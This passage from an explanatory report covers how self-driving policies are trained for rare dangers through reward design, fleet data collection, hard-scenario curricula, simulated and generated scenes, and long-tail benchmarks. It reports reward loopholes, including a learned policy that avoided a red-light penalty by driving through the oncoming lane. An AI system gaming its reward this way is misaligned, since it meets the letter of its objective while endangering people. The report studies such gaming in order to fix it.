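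Another approach is to train a policy on the cases where it fails. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language-action model, which is pretrained on images and text and adapted to output driving actions. They ran the model on its training scenes and collected every path that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area. For each failure, a program recorded what went wrong and when, then searched a bank of human paths for a similar one that would have been safe in that scene. They trained the model on these corrections, and then to maximize a reward.

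Its overall score on a standard benchmark rose from 87.7 to 91.7 out of 100. But most of the gain came from making more progress (81.1 to 87.2) and staying on the drivable area (95.8 to 98.2). The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 98.6 to 98.7. The benchmark also covers only four seconds of driving at a time, and a policy can't reveal failures in kinds of scenes the training set doesn't include.

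The choice of reward mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the corrected model for its overall benchmark score, that score rose from 88.6 to 91.1 even though the collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2, because the extra progress outweighed the extra collisions. They then wrote a reward that scores every unsafe path between 0 and 1 and every safe path between 2 and 2.75, and counts progress only for safe paths. This gave the same progress and brought the collision score back to 98.7.

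### Does a reward restore the missing weight?

A hand-written reward restores some of the weight that imitation fails to give to dangerous situations, but developers then have to get the weights right themselves. In the notation used earlier, reinforcement learning maximises

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃ + …

where qᵢ is how often situation i comes up in the simulator and rᵢ is the policy's average reward there. This matches minimising expected harm only if each qᵢ times the penalty is proportional to the real probability times the real harm. A developer can make up for a weak penalty by simulating the danger more often, or the other way round. If the simulator never produces the danger, no penalty is large enough.

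Published rewards often match harm poorly. Lu and colleagues' two penalties don't depend on speed, and at any given moment the penalty for being a metre off the road is twice the penalty for touching another vehicle. In an emergency, driving onto an empty verge may be the right thing to do. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses a collision penalty proportional to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second therefore raises the penalty by half, although it quadruples the energy of the crash.

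In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and found that at least 13 rewarded habits rather than outcomes. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. They also proposed measuring how much risk a reward tolerates by finding the crash probability at which driving scores no better than staying put. Under the most risk-averse reward they examined, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds and still score at least as well as staying put.

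The reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used also does badly on this test. It gives +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and 0 for neither, so on its own it scores a trip with a 50 per cent chance of a crash the same, on average, as not setting off. Their policy still caused collisions in well under 1 per cent of scenarios. A policy that can arrive without crashing gets the best score under almost any weights, just as a network that fits every type of situation doesn't need the right weights in its loss. The exact penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, which is more likely in an emergency.

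Rewards can also contain loopholes. Sisask and colleagues were working towards reproducing the Apple results on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to drive round it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators defined running a red light differently.

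The same policy got no reward for giving way to pedestrians. When someone used a crossing, it stopped before the crossing in 14 per cent of tests, passed behind the person in 71 per cent and drove in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues believe the Apple policy had a similar reward, yet it ran very few red lights, so loopholes like this are not inevitable. The network Sisask and colleagues used was a tenth of the size of Apple's and trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Apple's 9,500.

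Benchmark scores also have loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score for Waymo's long-tail dataset checks a path only at three and five seconds, so a policy trained on it can wander between those points. The paper's solution was to check every second during training. Developers can close such a loophole once they notice it, but a gap in the simulator is harder to notice. In Apple's simulator, every stationary obstacle is an immobile vehicle, so a motorcyclist lying in the road could appear only as a small parked vehicle.

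## How do developers find rare situations in fleet data?

Developers run small programs in the cars that flag unusual moments for upload, and they search stored recordings. Both methods work best for situations that someone can describe or that the current software visibly gets wrong. In one Waymo experiment, training more on difficult driving cut simulated collisions by about 15 per cent, but too much of this training made the policy worse at easy driving.

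### The collection loop

Tesla has described its process in a patent and several talks. Karpathy (2025), in *System and method for obtaining training data*, a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, gives the example of a tyre lying in the road. The process works like this:

1. Engineers gather between 100 and 1,000 pictures of tyres on roads and train a small classifier to recognise them. Its input comes from a middle layer of the network that already runs in the car, so it needs little extra computing power.
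2. Tesla sends the classifier to its cars without changing the driving software. When the classifier's score passes a threshold, the car saves the images. Extra conditions, such as a limit of one recording every 30 minutes, reduce duplicates.
3. The car uploads the images along with details such as its location, speed and steering.
4. People discard the false alarms and label the rest.
5. Engineers add the new images to the training data, retrain the driving network and send it out to the cars.

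A patent doesn't prove that a company works exactly this way, but Tesla's talks describe the same loop. In *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, Karpathy, then head of the company's AI work, said Tesla's software used to detect a bicycle on the back of a car as a separate vehicle. The team collected similar images from the fleet and labelled the car and bicycle in each as a single car, which improved the detector.

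The failure also becomes a regression test for later versions. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, showed an old incident in which a Tesla passed too close to a pedestrian, then showed a newer network moving over much earlier in the same scene. Because the newer version takes a different path, Tesla has to generate the video that the car's cameras would have recorded along it. Passing such tests shows only that the known failures have been fixed.

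False alarms are a serious problem when the target is rare. Suppose tyres appear in one clip in a million, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also flags one ordinary clip in 1,000. It would upload about 1,100 false alarms for every tyre it found. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also reject the tyres that look least like the original pictures, which are the most useful to collect. As a partial solution, the patent describes a server that can tell cars passing a location to upload their images regardless of the classifier's score, once enough other cars have reported something there.

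### What sets off a recording

A named object is only one kind of trigger. Tesla's talks describe several others, and each has its own blind spot:

| Trigger | What starts the recording | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | The driver steers, brakes or switches the system off | Dangers the driver doesn't notice |
| Silent comparison | A network's prediction differs from what the driver or another vehicle does | Mistakes that the network and the driver share |
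| Inconsistent perception | Cameras or radar disagree, or a detection flickers | Steady, confident mistakes |
| Named-object classifier | The scene resembles a set of examples | Anything nobody thought to look for |

According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla engineers noticed that the boxes their software drew around partly hidden stop signs kept flickering on and off. They trained a classifier on the examples they had, sent it to the fleet and got back tens of thousands more.

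Tesla does silent comparison by running a new network in customers' cars without letting it control anything, which the company calls shadow mode. Karpathy's 2019 example was predicting when another car would cut in. Tesla collected recordings of cars changing lanes and automatically labelled the seconds before each change, since the recording showed what happened next. This produced about half a million labelled images. The trained network then ran in shadow mode, and the cars uploaded its mistakes, both the cut-ins it missed and the ones it predicted that never happened. After several rounds of this, Tesla switched the network on.

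Silent comparison works well for predictions like this because the outcome shows whether the prediction was correct. It is less informative about driving decisions. If the network would have passed an obstacle on the left and the driver went right, both choices may have been safe. The silent network's errors also never affect the car's path, so the comparison can't reveal covariate shift.

Two years later, Tesla was using more than 200 triggers to build a camera-only system for detecting objects, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). The newsletter Dynamically Typed puts the number at 221, all written by hand. The team spent four months on the triggers, repeated the loop seven times, and ended up with a million ten-second videos.

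### Searching stored recordings

Waymo built its public long-tail dataset by searching logs of past drives. Its software had already labelled the logs with the positions, tracks and predicted movements of road users, so engineers could write rules to find particular events, such as an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path or a cyclist losing control nearby. They also used Gemini to search for unusual objects.

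Xu and colleagues sorted the results into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, debris and animals, special vehicles such as ambulances, a "spotlight" group of hand-picked scenes, and everything else. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, of which only 2,037 are for training. They give the dataset's total length as about 12 hours, but the segments add up to 22.3 hours, which is also the figure in *nuReasoning*.

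Human reviewers removed false alarms but couldn't recover scenes that the automatic filters had wrongly rejected. If just 0.03 per cent of the rejected miles were also long-tail driving, the filters would have missed nearly half of it. The dataset is therefore more useful as a collection of examples than as a measure of how often such events happen.

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the rarity of scenes from several datasets, and Waymo's scored much higher than the others. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Gemini had also helped choose some of the scenes.

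For part of the dataset, experts also picked the moment when the car had to make a decision and rated three possible paths out of 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. A path whose only fault is a safety violation would therefore get 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. The labels for a dangerous scene may therefore not reflect how much harm a mistake would do there.

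Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, used a language model to screen driving clips for the nuReasoning dataset. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the difficulty of each 30-second clip from its front-camera video, on a scale from 1, for routine driving, to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 81.72 per cent of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

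That acceptance rate isn't comparable with the much lower 30 per cent in Waymo's human review, because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs and the companies used different criteria. The rule that something unusual must change what the car does could exclude a clip in which the car should have braked but didn't, and that situation may be more dangerous than any the search keeps. The front camera could also miss a threat from the side or behind.

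### Mobileye's Meteor

Meteor, Mobileye's in-house search tool, starts from the current network's failures. It uses a vision-language model to guess what a failure has in common with others, then looks for more examples to test the guess.

In one of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's examples, the hypothesis is that a detector does badly on people whose legs or heads are hidden. Meteor tests this by searching descriptions of millions of hours of driving for phrases such as "feet hidden by car hood". A model has already written a description of about 120 words for every clip and scored it for rarity and visibility. If the network's average loss on the retrieved examples is much higher than usual, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and sends those examples to training.

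The aim is to reduce

max over s of [average loss over G(s)]

where s is a scenario with a name and G(s) is a set of variations on it, real or generated. Taking the maximum picks out the worst scenario, and averaging within each scenario protects against bad labels. Suppose one mislabelled image has a loss of 9 while similar images average 0.1, and people with hidden legs average 2. A method that chased the worst single image would concentrate on the labelling error, but this one would concentrate on the people.

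The result depends on how Meteor divides driving into scenarios. If it splits images of people whose legs are hidden into day and night, the worse half must have an average loss at least as high as the whole group's. Finer splits therefore tend to produce groups with higher average losses, and splitting down to single images would bring back the problem with bad labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that Meteor can name, so Meteor's vocabulary largely determines what the network is trained on.

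There is little public evidence of how well this works. Neither their post nor Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) gives error rates before and after using Meteor. Mobileye also says that the tool doesn't target "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable. Leaving them out makes sense for training, since there is little to learn from a coincidence, but together they could still account for a substantial share of the risk.

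### Does training on hard scenarios help?

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled test of this idea by Waymo researchers. Most driving offers little to learn from. In about half of a random sample of Waymo's data, the car was the only moving road user.

Researchers used simulations that Waymo had already run to predict how difficult a driving scene would be. In the simulations, experimental planners drove through recorded scenes, and the researchers labeled each scene by whether the planner had caused a collision or near miss. They turned each scene into two top-down pictures, one of the car's own path and one of the road and everyone else on it. One network compressed the pictures into a list of numbers, and a second learned to predict a collision or near miss from those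 numbers. The second network trained on 5,600 scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without.

The researchers then scored more than five million ten-second segments of newer driving and sorted them into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained a new policy to imitate the recorded driving, using different mixtures of the groups, and tested it in simulation on 20,000 segments drawn at random. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

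| Training data | Collisions | Left the route | Any failure | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Under the gradual schedule, every group started with equal weight. By the end of training, about 35 per cent of the examples came from the hardest group and about 1 per cent from the easiest.

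Bronstein and colleagues report that the gradual schedule, using 10 per cent of the data, produced 15 per cent fewer collisions and 14 per cent better route adherence than training on everything. The drop in collisions is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The 14 per cent refers to departures from the route, which fell from 1.38 to 1.19 per cent of segments. This improvement is much less certain, because the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. A random tenth of the data also did about as well as the full dataset, so the reduction in data didn't depend on choosing hard segments.

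A policy trained only on the hardest tenth did no better, and sometimes worse, on easy segments, where it was more likely to leave the route or the road. Adding the easiest tenth to the training data largely fixed this. The mixture had a collision rate of 1.28 per cent and an overall failure rate of 2.94 per cent, close to the gradual schedule's results, but used twice as much data.

In these tests, the other road users replayed their recorded movements. The researchers also tried busier scenes in which some of the other vehicles could react. A policy trained with extra weight on hard segments collided in 1.16 per cent of these scenes, compared with 1.47 per cent for one trained on a random tenth of the data. But it covered less of the route, 75.5 per cent compared with 84.6 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from driving more slowly.

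Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with cloning, which led to the fewest failures after training on the hardest tenth and the most after training on only the hardest hundredth. This supports the main finding with a second training method, but it isn't independent confirmation because both studies came from the same company and used similar predictions of difficulty.

Both studies also treated difficulty as the chance of a collision or near miss, regardless of severity, so a scrape with a parked car would count the same as a fatal collision with a pedestrian. Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding severity to the labels, which would make the selection better reflect expected harm.

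### What a search can't find

At a 2021 conference, someone asked Karpathy whether Tesla could write triggers automatically. According to TechTalks, he replied that a challenge such as entering or leaving a tunnel is something "you as a person have to intuit". This is less true now that a tool like Meteor can propose scenarios. But Meteor still has to start from a failure, and it can detect one only if the training data contains the right answer.

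A more basic limitation is that many searches depend on the same perception they are supposed to improve. Waymo's rules and difficulty predictions both work from lists of objects that software has detected. If the software missed a piece of debris, the log may show an empty road. Tesla's small classifiers take their input from the driving network, so they can't use detail the network has discarded.

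Developers can partly solve this problem by analysing recordings with larger networks that are too slow to run in a car but can use later frames to interpret earlier ones. An object that is unrecognisable at 80 metres may be obvious two seconds later. Human reactions also help, because a driver who swerves on an apparently empty road has probably seen something the software missed. Driverless cars lack that clue, but the movements of surrounding traffic might provide a similar one.

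### When rare events stop looking rare

Filling the training data with rare events can make a network overestimate their probability. Suppose that one in 100 cars drifting towards the lane line actually cuts in, and that a certain movement is ten times as common among cars that cut in as among those that don't. On the road, a car making that movement has about a 9 per cent chance of cutting in. If half of the training examples are cut-ins, the network will learn to estimate the chance at 91 per cent, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

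Keeping only clips in which the car reacted, as nuReasoning's search did, is also risky because a policy trained on nothing else would get many examples of unusual objects that required braking and hardly any of ones it could safely ignore.

The standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each example by its real frequency divided by its frequency in training. Bronstein and colleagues tried this with a training method that drew more segments from the groups where the policy was currently doing worst. At the method's strongest setting, at least 75 per cent of the examples came from the hardest tenth. Without correction, the policy collided in 1.06 per cent of test segments, the lowest rate in the study. The rate was 1.47 per cent with half-strength correction and 1.99 per cent with full correction, which was worse than ordinary training.

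Full correction restores the original average, which removes the extra emphasis on hard segments, but it also makes training noisier. If the other nine groups shared the remaining quarter of the examples equally, each of their segments would count about 27 times as much as one from the hardest group. The results suggest that the policy improved because hard segments had more influence on training than their frequency in the data would give them, not just because it saw them more often. The pattern wasn't entirely consistent, as one variant that sampled more evenly and allowed small departures from the exact correction had a collision rate of 1.16 per cent.

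Developers can give hard cases extra weight when training a policy to act, but they need realistic frequencies when the network must estimate how likely something is. Tesla trained its cut-in detector on a collection full of lane changes, then ran it silently in ordinary traffic, where engineers could count its false alarms before letting it control the car.

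## Can simulated and generated scenes supply the missing experience?

Simulated and generated scenes can supply part of the missing experience. Engineers can simulate a rare hazard, such as a sofa on the motorway, as often as they want, and training on invented hazards has reduced crashes in simulation. But whoever builds a scene also has to decide how people behave in it, and few published studies have tested the resulting policy in a real car.

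### Four ways to make a rare scene

The most cautious method is to alter a recorded drive, as with ChauffeurNet's altered paths. AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, goes further by turning multi-camera recordings into a three-dimensional scene. It can render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions the real car never occupied. The road surface, signs and buildings come from the recording, but the other road users may not react realistically when the car does something new.

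Developers can also train a simulated road user to create dangerous situations for the policy. *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data* rewarded a simulated vehicle for collisions and for violating a minimum safe distance. The vehicle learned to change lanes into the tested car from its blind spot, which exposed the car's restricted field of view. The vehicles may move realistically, but the manoeuvre comes from these rewards rather than from a real driver's intentions.

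A third method is to reconstruct real crashes, as Volvo and Uber both did after the Tempe crash. These dangerous situations certainly happened, but engineers have to guess what everyone would have done if the car had acted differently. The method also works only for crashes that somebody recorded in enough detail.

A driving world model is a neural network that generates sensor data, usually video, showing how a scene could unfold. Examples include Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, both from 2025. According to *OpenLongTail*, existing driving generators usually either produce inconsistent camera views or need extra inputs, such as lidar and 3D bounding boxes, that an ordinary dashcam recording lacks.

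| Method | Kept from reality | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a recorded scene | Place, appearance, original traffic | The change and its consequences |
| Training an attacker | Road layout, vehicle physics | The attacker's behaviour |
| Reconstructing a crash | The event, as far as the evidence goes | Missing details, alternative outcomes |
| Generating video | Any recording or layout used as input | Everything else in the picture |

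Many systems combine these methods. A developer might reconstruct a junction from a recording, add an attacker, and generate the video afterwards.

### Near misses and the seesaw problem

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University studied which simulated events are most useful for training. Their 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, describes a method that concentrates training on safety-critical moments, including near misses, instead of routine driving. Dense learning builds on the group's earlier method for testing cars, which cuts uneventful moments out of simulated drives.

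The study addresses what Henry Liu, co-author of the theorem about noisy gradients, calls the seesaw problem. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, Liu explains that after engineers find a failure and train on simulated variations of it, another side of the same problem or a new one appears. His group found that training on both crashes and near misses works better than training on crashes alone. Near misses were about a thousand times more common than crashes in the group's simulations.

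Near misses help a great deal simply because they are more common than crashes. A crash that occurs in one in a million clips is missing from nearly every training batch of 1,000 clips, but near misses a thousand times as common would appear in about 63 per cent of batches.

Near misses also show what worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulated car meets 100,000 dangerous cut-ins, and every one that doesn't end in a crash is a near miss:

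| | Braked hard | Swerved |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 96,000 | 4,000 |
| Crashes | 60 | 40 |
| Near misses | 95,940 | 3,960 |
| Crash rate | 0.06% | 1% |

Braking is 16 times safer than swerving, yet it came before 60 per cent of the crashes. A policy trained only to avoid repeating what it did in those crashes might learn to brake less, and then crash in some of the situations it used to handle. This is a plausible cause of the seesaw problem. Rerunning the 60 braking crashes with a swerve wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, since swerving might have been better in those cases. The policy needs the 95,940 cases in which braking worked to learn that braking is usually right.

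However, a near miss isn't always an example of good driving. The other driver may have swerved, or the car may have been lucky. The ratio of a thousand to one also depends on how close an encounter must be to count as a near miss. And some crashes have few corresponding near misses to learn from. A car that never detects a pedestrian makes no evasive manoeuvre, whether or not it hits them.

University of Michigan Engineering reports a 90 per cent improvement in "safety performance" from tests at Mcity, the university's test track, although a photo caption on the same page says "up to 90%". The announcement doesn't define the measure or identify the baseline. If the figure refers to crashes, they could have fallen from 50 per 100 staged dangers to five, or from ten to one, which would leave very different levels of risk. *Self-driving cars*, a page from the Center for Connected and Automated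 Transportation, which helped pay for the research, repeats the figure without defining it. Both pages also mention a 99.9 per cent reduction in testing miles, but that figure comes from the group's work on testing and doesn't measure how safely the trained car drives.

The track test is still a useful step beyond simulation. But the track has only the dangers researchers set up, so the result can't show how often the seesaw effect would occur on public roads.

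An earlier proposal, *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), trains other vehicles to cause near misses, then trains the car to evade them and keep driving. Because the other vehicles also learn, they can keep adapting as the car improves, whereas a fixed set of near misses would eventually become too easy.

### Generated views in OpenLongTail

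OpenLongTail adds camera views to videos of real events, which is more modest than inventing new dangers. It takes a video from a single front camera, estimates how the car was moving, and generates the missing side and rear views. This makes dashcam recordings usable by policies that need several cameras.

The generated views are plausible guesses at what was there. Even for the left-facing camera, the easiest of the five views, the generated images of unfamiliar scenes differed from the real ones by a root-mean-square error of about 22 per cent of the full brightness range. But the generated views were much more consistent with one another than those from competing methods. About 82 per cent of matching points between views fit the camera geometry, compared with 19 per cent for the next-best method.

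The researchers fine-tuned NVIDIA's vision-language-action model Alpamayo R1 on several data mixtures and tested each version in closed loop in AlpaSim. Two of the model's four input views came from the front camera, and the other two were either real or generated.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 ordinary clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
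| Ordinary clips and real NVIDIA long-tail views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Ordinary clips and generated NVIDIA long-tail views | 0.748 | 0% |
| As above, all real, with Waymo long-tail clips | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| As above, all generated, with Waymo long-tail clips | 0.748 | 5.6% |

A set of 10,000 randomly chosen clips, with no special long-tail data, produced 85 per cent of the gain that the paper emphasises, a rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748 with generated views. Perhaps the model mainly needed to adapt to the task. The generated long-tail views added a further 0.032, compared with 0.048 for real ones.

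Adding Waymo's long-tail clips did not improve the overall score further. It stayed at 0.748 with generated views and fell from 0.764 to 0.736 with real views. With the generated Waymo views, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.765 on uncommon vehicles but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections.

The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the sources. The NVIDIA data contained 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, while the Waymo data contained none. The NVIDIA data also had 671 examples of situations such as cones overriding the lane markings, compared with 52 in the Waymo data. The tests at complex intersections included both kinds of situation. Adding more rare scenes doesn't necessarily help if they don't include the situations being tested.

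The collision rates are also much less certain than they look. The paper describes 53 test events with two runs each, but its averages are consistent with a table of only 18 cases: eight complex intersections, six uncommon vehicles, two cyclists and two work zones. If so, 11.1 per cent is two collisions and 5.6 per cent is one. The test therefore can't establish whether real views are safer than generated ones, or whether the Waymo clips made the model more dangerous.

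It also does not test whether a model can learn from an invented event, because the unusual events were real. M4World's synthetic trucks hauling trees are better evidence on that question. They greatly improved detection, but recognising a truck is easier to check than predicting how people near it will behave.

### Language models as road users

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds people and vehicles to real scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and uses a language model to generate their behaviour. Each person or vehicle has a written role and receives a description of its surroundings every two seconds. A person can, for example, walk, pick up an object or get into a vehicle, and a vehicle can park or change lanes.

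The language model chooses the action, and other software turns it into movement. This division matters because language models are poor at controlling motion directly. The model achieved the intended behaviour in 79.2 per cent of checks when it wrote out a person's path itself, and in 88.9 per cent when a separate network generated the path. The checks covered ten types of scenario, such as moving a traffic cone or boarding a vehicle.

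The benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types. Gu and colleagues used part of it to test planners trained on ordinary nuPlan data and not adapted to the new scenes. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a run in which the planner causes a collision scores 0.

| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple car-following rule | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
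| PDM Closed, rule-based | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PDM Hybrid, rules and learning | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PLUTO, learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| UrbanDriver, learned | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

The learned planners in the table made more progress than the rule-based ones but were less safe than PDM Closed. This is consistent with ordinary data leaving gaps in a policy's experience, but it doesn't show that training on these scenes would fill those gaps, since none of the planners were trained on them.

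The scenes also have some artificial features. The simulated people moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, compared with 0.97 in the real recordings. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a person with a task probably moves more than someone waiting at a kerb. But a car has much less time to react to someone moving twice as fast.

The people in the collision tests also didn't react to the car. To save time, Gu and colleagues generated three versions of the people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner. The three simulations took 1.5 hours, compared with 15.1 hours for another set of tests in which the language model responded live. That extra time will matter to a developer who wants millions of reactive training scenes.

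### Generators have also seen few rare events

A generator trained on recorded driving has the same shortage of rare events as the policy it is supposed to help. It may leave out dangers missing from the recordings or show them unrealistically.

Some evidence suggests that learned traffic simulators can reproduce crashes realistically. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes NeuralNDE, which simulates traffic at a roundabout. NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The mix of crash types and severities also resembled that in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

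But crashes at this roundabout were roughly a hundred times as frequent per kilometre as the US average for human drivers, so there was a substantial record to compare the simulator with. A danger that has happened only once or twice can't be checked this way. A simulator can also get the overall crash rate right while making particular kinds of crash unrealistic.

World models can draw on information from outside driving. OpenLongTail adapts Wan 2.1, a general video generator, using about 200,000 driving clips. A model like this may have learned what a horse looks like from films that contain no cars. That could help it draw a loose horse on a motorway, but it helps less with predicting what the horse will do when a lorry brakes beside it. Language models have a similar advantage because people have written about many more strange events than any fleet has recorded, though seldom with exact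 speeds and distances.

None of these sources shows how often an event happens. A developer can generate 10,000 scenes of fallen motorcyclists without knowing whether motorcyclists fall once in a million clips or once in a billion. Generated scenes can therefore supply the missing examples, but the developer still has to choose how much weight to give them.

### Dangers that no driver could avoid

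An attacker rewarded only for collisions can easily succeed by driving into the side of the policy's car when it has nowhere to go, which teaches the policy little. Most collisions can be unavoidable even without an attacker, as they were when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their self-play policy on recorded traffic.

A better target for the attacker is the difference between the policy and a very good driver:

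training value = P(policy crashes) − P(best possible driver crashes)

If a collision is unavoidable, the policy and an ideal driver both crash with probability 1, so the scene has no value. If the policy crashes 60 per cent of the time and an ideal driver would crash 5 per cent of the time, the value is the difference, 0.55. Nobody knows exactly what an ideal driver could do, so researchers have to approximate it.

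*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes a method that tries to generate only scenes the car can resolve and predicts the policy's current chance of success in each one. The prediction is useful because scenes in which the policy always fails or always succeeds offer reinforcement learning little contrast between better and worse actions. If the chance of success is s, the variance of the outcome is s(1 − s), which is zero in both cases. The method reached its performance threshold in 59 per cent of the training steps that ordinary adversarial training needed, and its final crash rate was 26 per cent lower. Choosing scenes by the policy's current ability also worked better than using its past results or a fixed order.

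*ScenePilot* (2026) aims for a similar boundary by rewarding its generator for near misses as well as for danger. It trains a small network to estimate risk from six features of an encounter, because actual collisions are too sparse to provide a good training signal. The network learned from 400,000 simulated steps across only eight scenarios, so its estimates of near misses may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

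These filters can remove useful training scenes, because a car can often reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid. Slowing from 15 to 5 metres per second before impact removes almost 90 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. If the generator discards every scene that must end in a collision, the policy gets no training in how to do this. Keeping some of these scenes makes sense if the reward depends on impact speed.

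An attacker can also break the laws of physics or behave in ways no person would. Gu and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the language model choose only a vehicle's manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and leaving the steering to the simulator's route planner. This caused far fewer collisions than giving the model direct control. Tighter limits on the attacker make scenes more believable but exclude more of the odd behaviour found in the tail.

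### Does practising dangers make a car timid?

If nearly every parked van in training hides a child, a policy may learn to drive very slowly past every parked van. Penalising near misses can have a similar effect, since the car may get a penalty for an encounter it handled well.

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) offers some evidence of this from reward design. A driving policy trained only for safety scored 81.5 out of 100 on progress, compared with 88.8 for one trained only for progress. Training for progress first and safety second gave the best overall score, 91.8. The researchers then added a reward based on time to collision, the seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Safety scores rose, but progress fell to 86.9 and the overall score to 91.2. They concluded that the extra reward made the policy too cautious, although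 that judgement depends on how the benchmark weighs safety against progress.

A driving policy can also become extremely cautious without any training on dangers. In SemanticPlan, letting a language model stop the car reduced the average penalty for disobeying traffic police or entering areas the car should have avoided from 0.561 to 0.146. But progress in those scenes fell from 0.600 to 0.395, and the overall score also fell.

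Hard training scenes can also have the opposite effect. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) compares policies trained on three mixtures of traffic. The policy trained on the busiest mixture, which had the smallest gaps between vehicles, entered a narrow gap and hit another car. It may have learned to treat tight gaps as normal, but this is one example, and the paper says it doesn't establish a cause. The shortest time to collision in that mixture was 6.88 seconds, which indicates busy traffic rather than an emergency.

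The results in *From Attacks to Curricula* suggest that timidity is avoidable, because its policy completed more of its routes and crashed less often than the adversarial baseline. Bronstein and colleagues found something similar with recorded driving. Training on hard scenes alone reduced progress, but shifting gradually towards them avoided most of that loss.

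## What can a car do in a situation unlike anything in its training data?

The car can try to use general knowledge to work out a response, or it can recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and slow down, stop or ask a person for help. Models that use knowledge from outside driving beat conventional planners on some long-tail benchmarks, but their scores are still low, and the paths they plan often don't match their written reasoning. Asking for help works only if the car detects that it needs help and someone is available.

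### Knowledge from outside driving

A vision-language-action model is pretrained on general images and text, so it may have learned about floods or people directing traffic even if no car in the fleet ever recorded them. Models differ in how they turn that knowledge into a path. Poutine, an entry in Waymo's 2025 long-tail challenge, generates text that gives its reasoning and then the car's future positions. nuVLA, a model built for the *nuReasoning* dataset, passes the language model's internal representation of the scene to a separate network that generates the path.

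A car may recognise an object but fail to locate it precisely or predict where it will go. In the *nuReasoning* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no extra driving training, correctly answered 73 per cent of multiple-choice questions about motion. It was right less than 3 per cent of the time when it had to give coordinates, and none of its predicted five-second paths averaged within a metre of the real one. Training on the dataset raised the best model's accuracy on coordinates to 52 per cent, but its predicted paths were still almost never that close.

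### Scores on long-tail benchmarks

Waymo's long-tail dataset uses a measure called the rater feedback score, which compares a planned path with the three expert-rated paths for that scene. Xu and colleagues allow some deviation from each rated path. At normal speeds, this is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and nearly twice as much after five. Within those limits, the planned path gets the full rating. Beyond them, it gets

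rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

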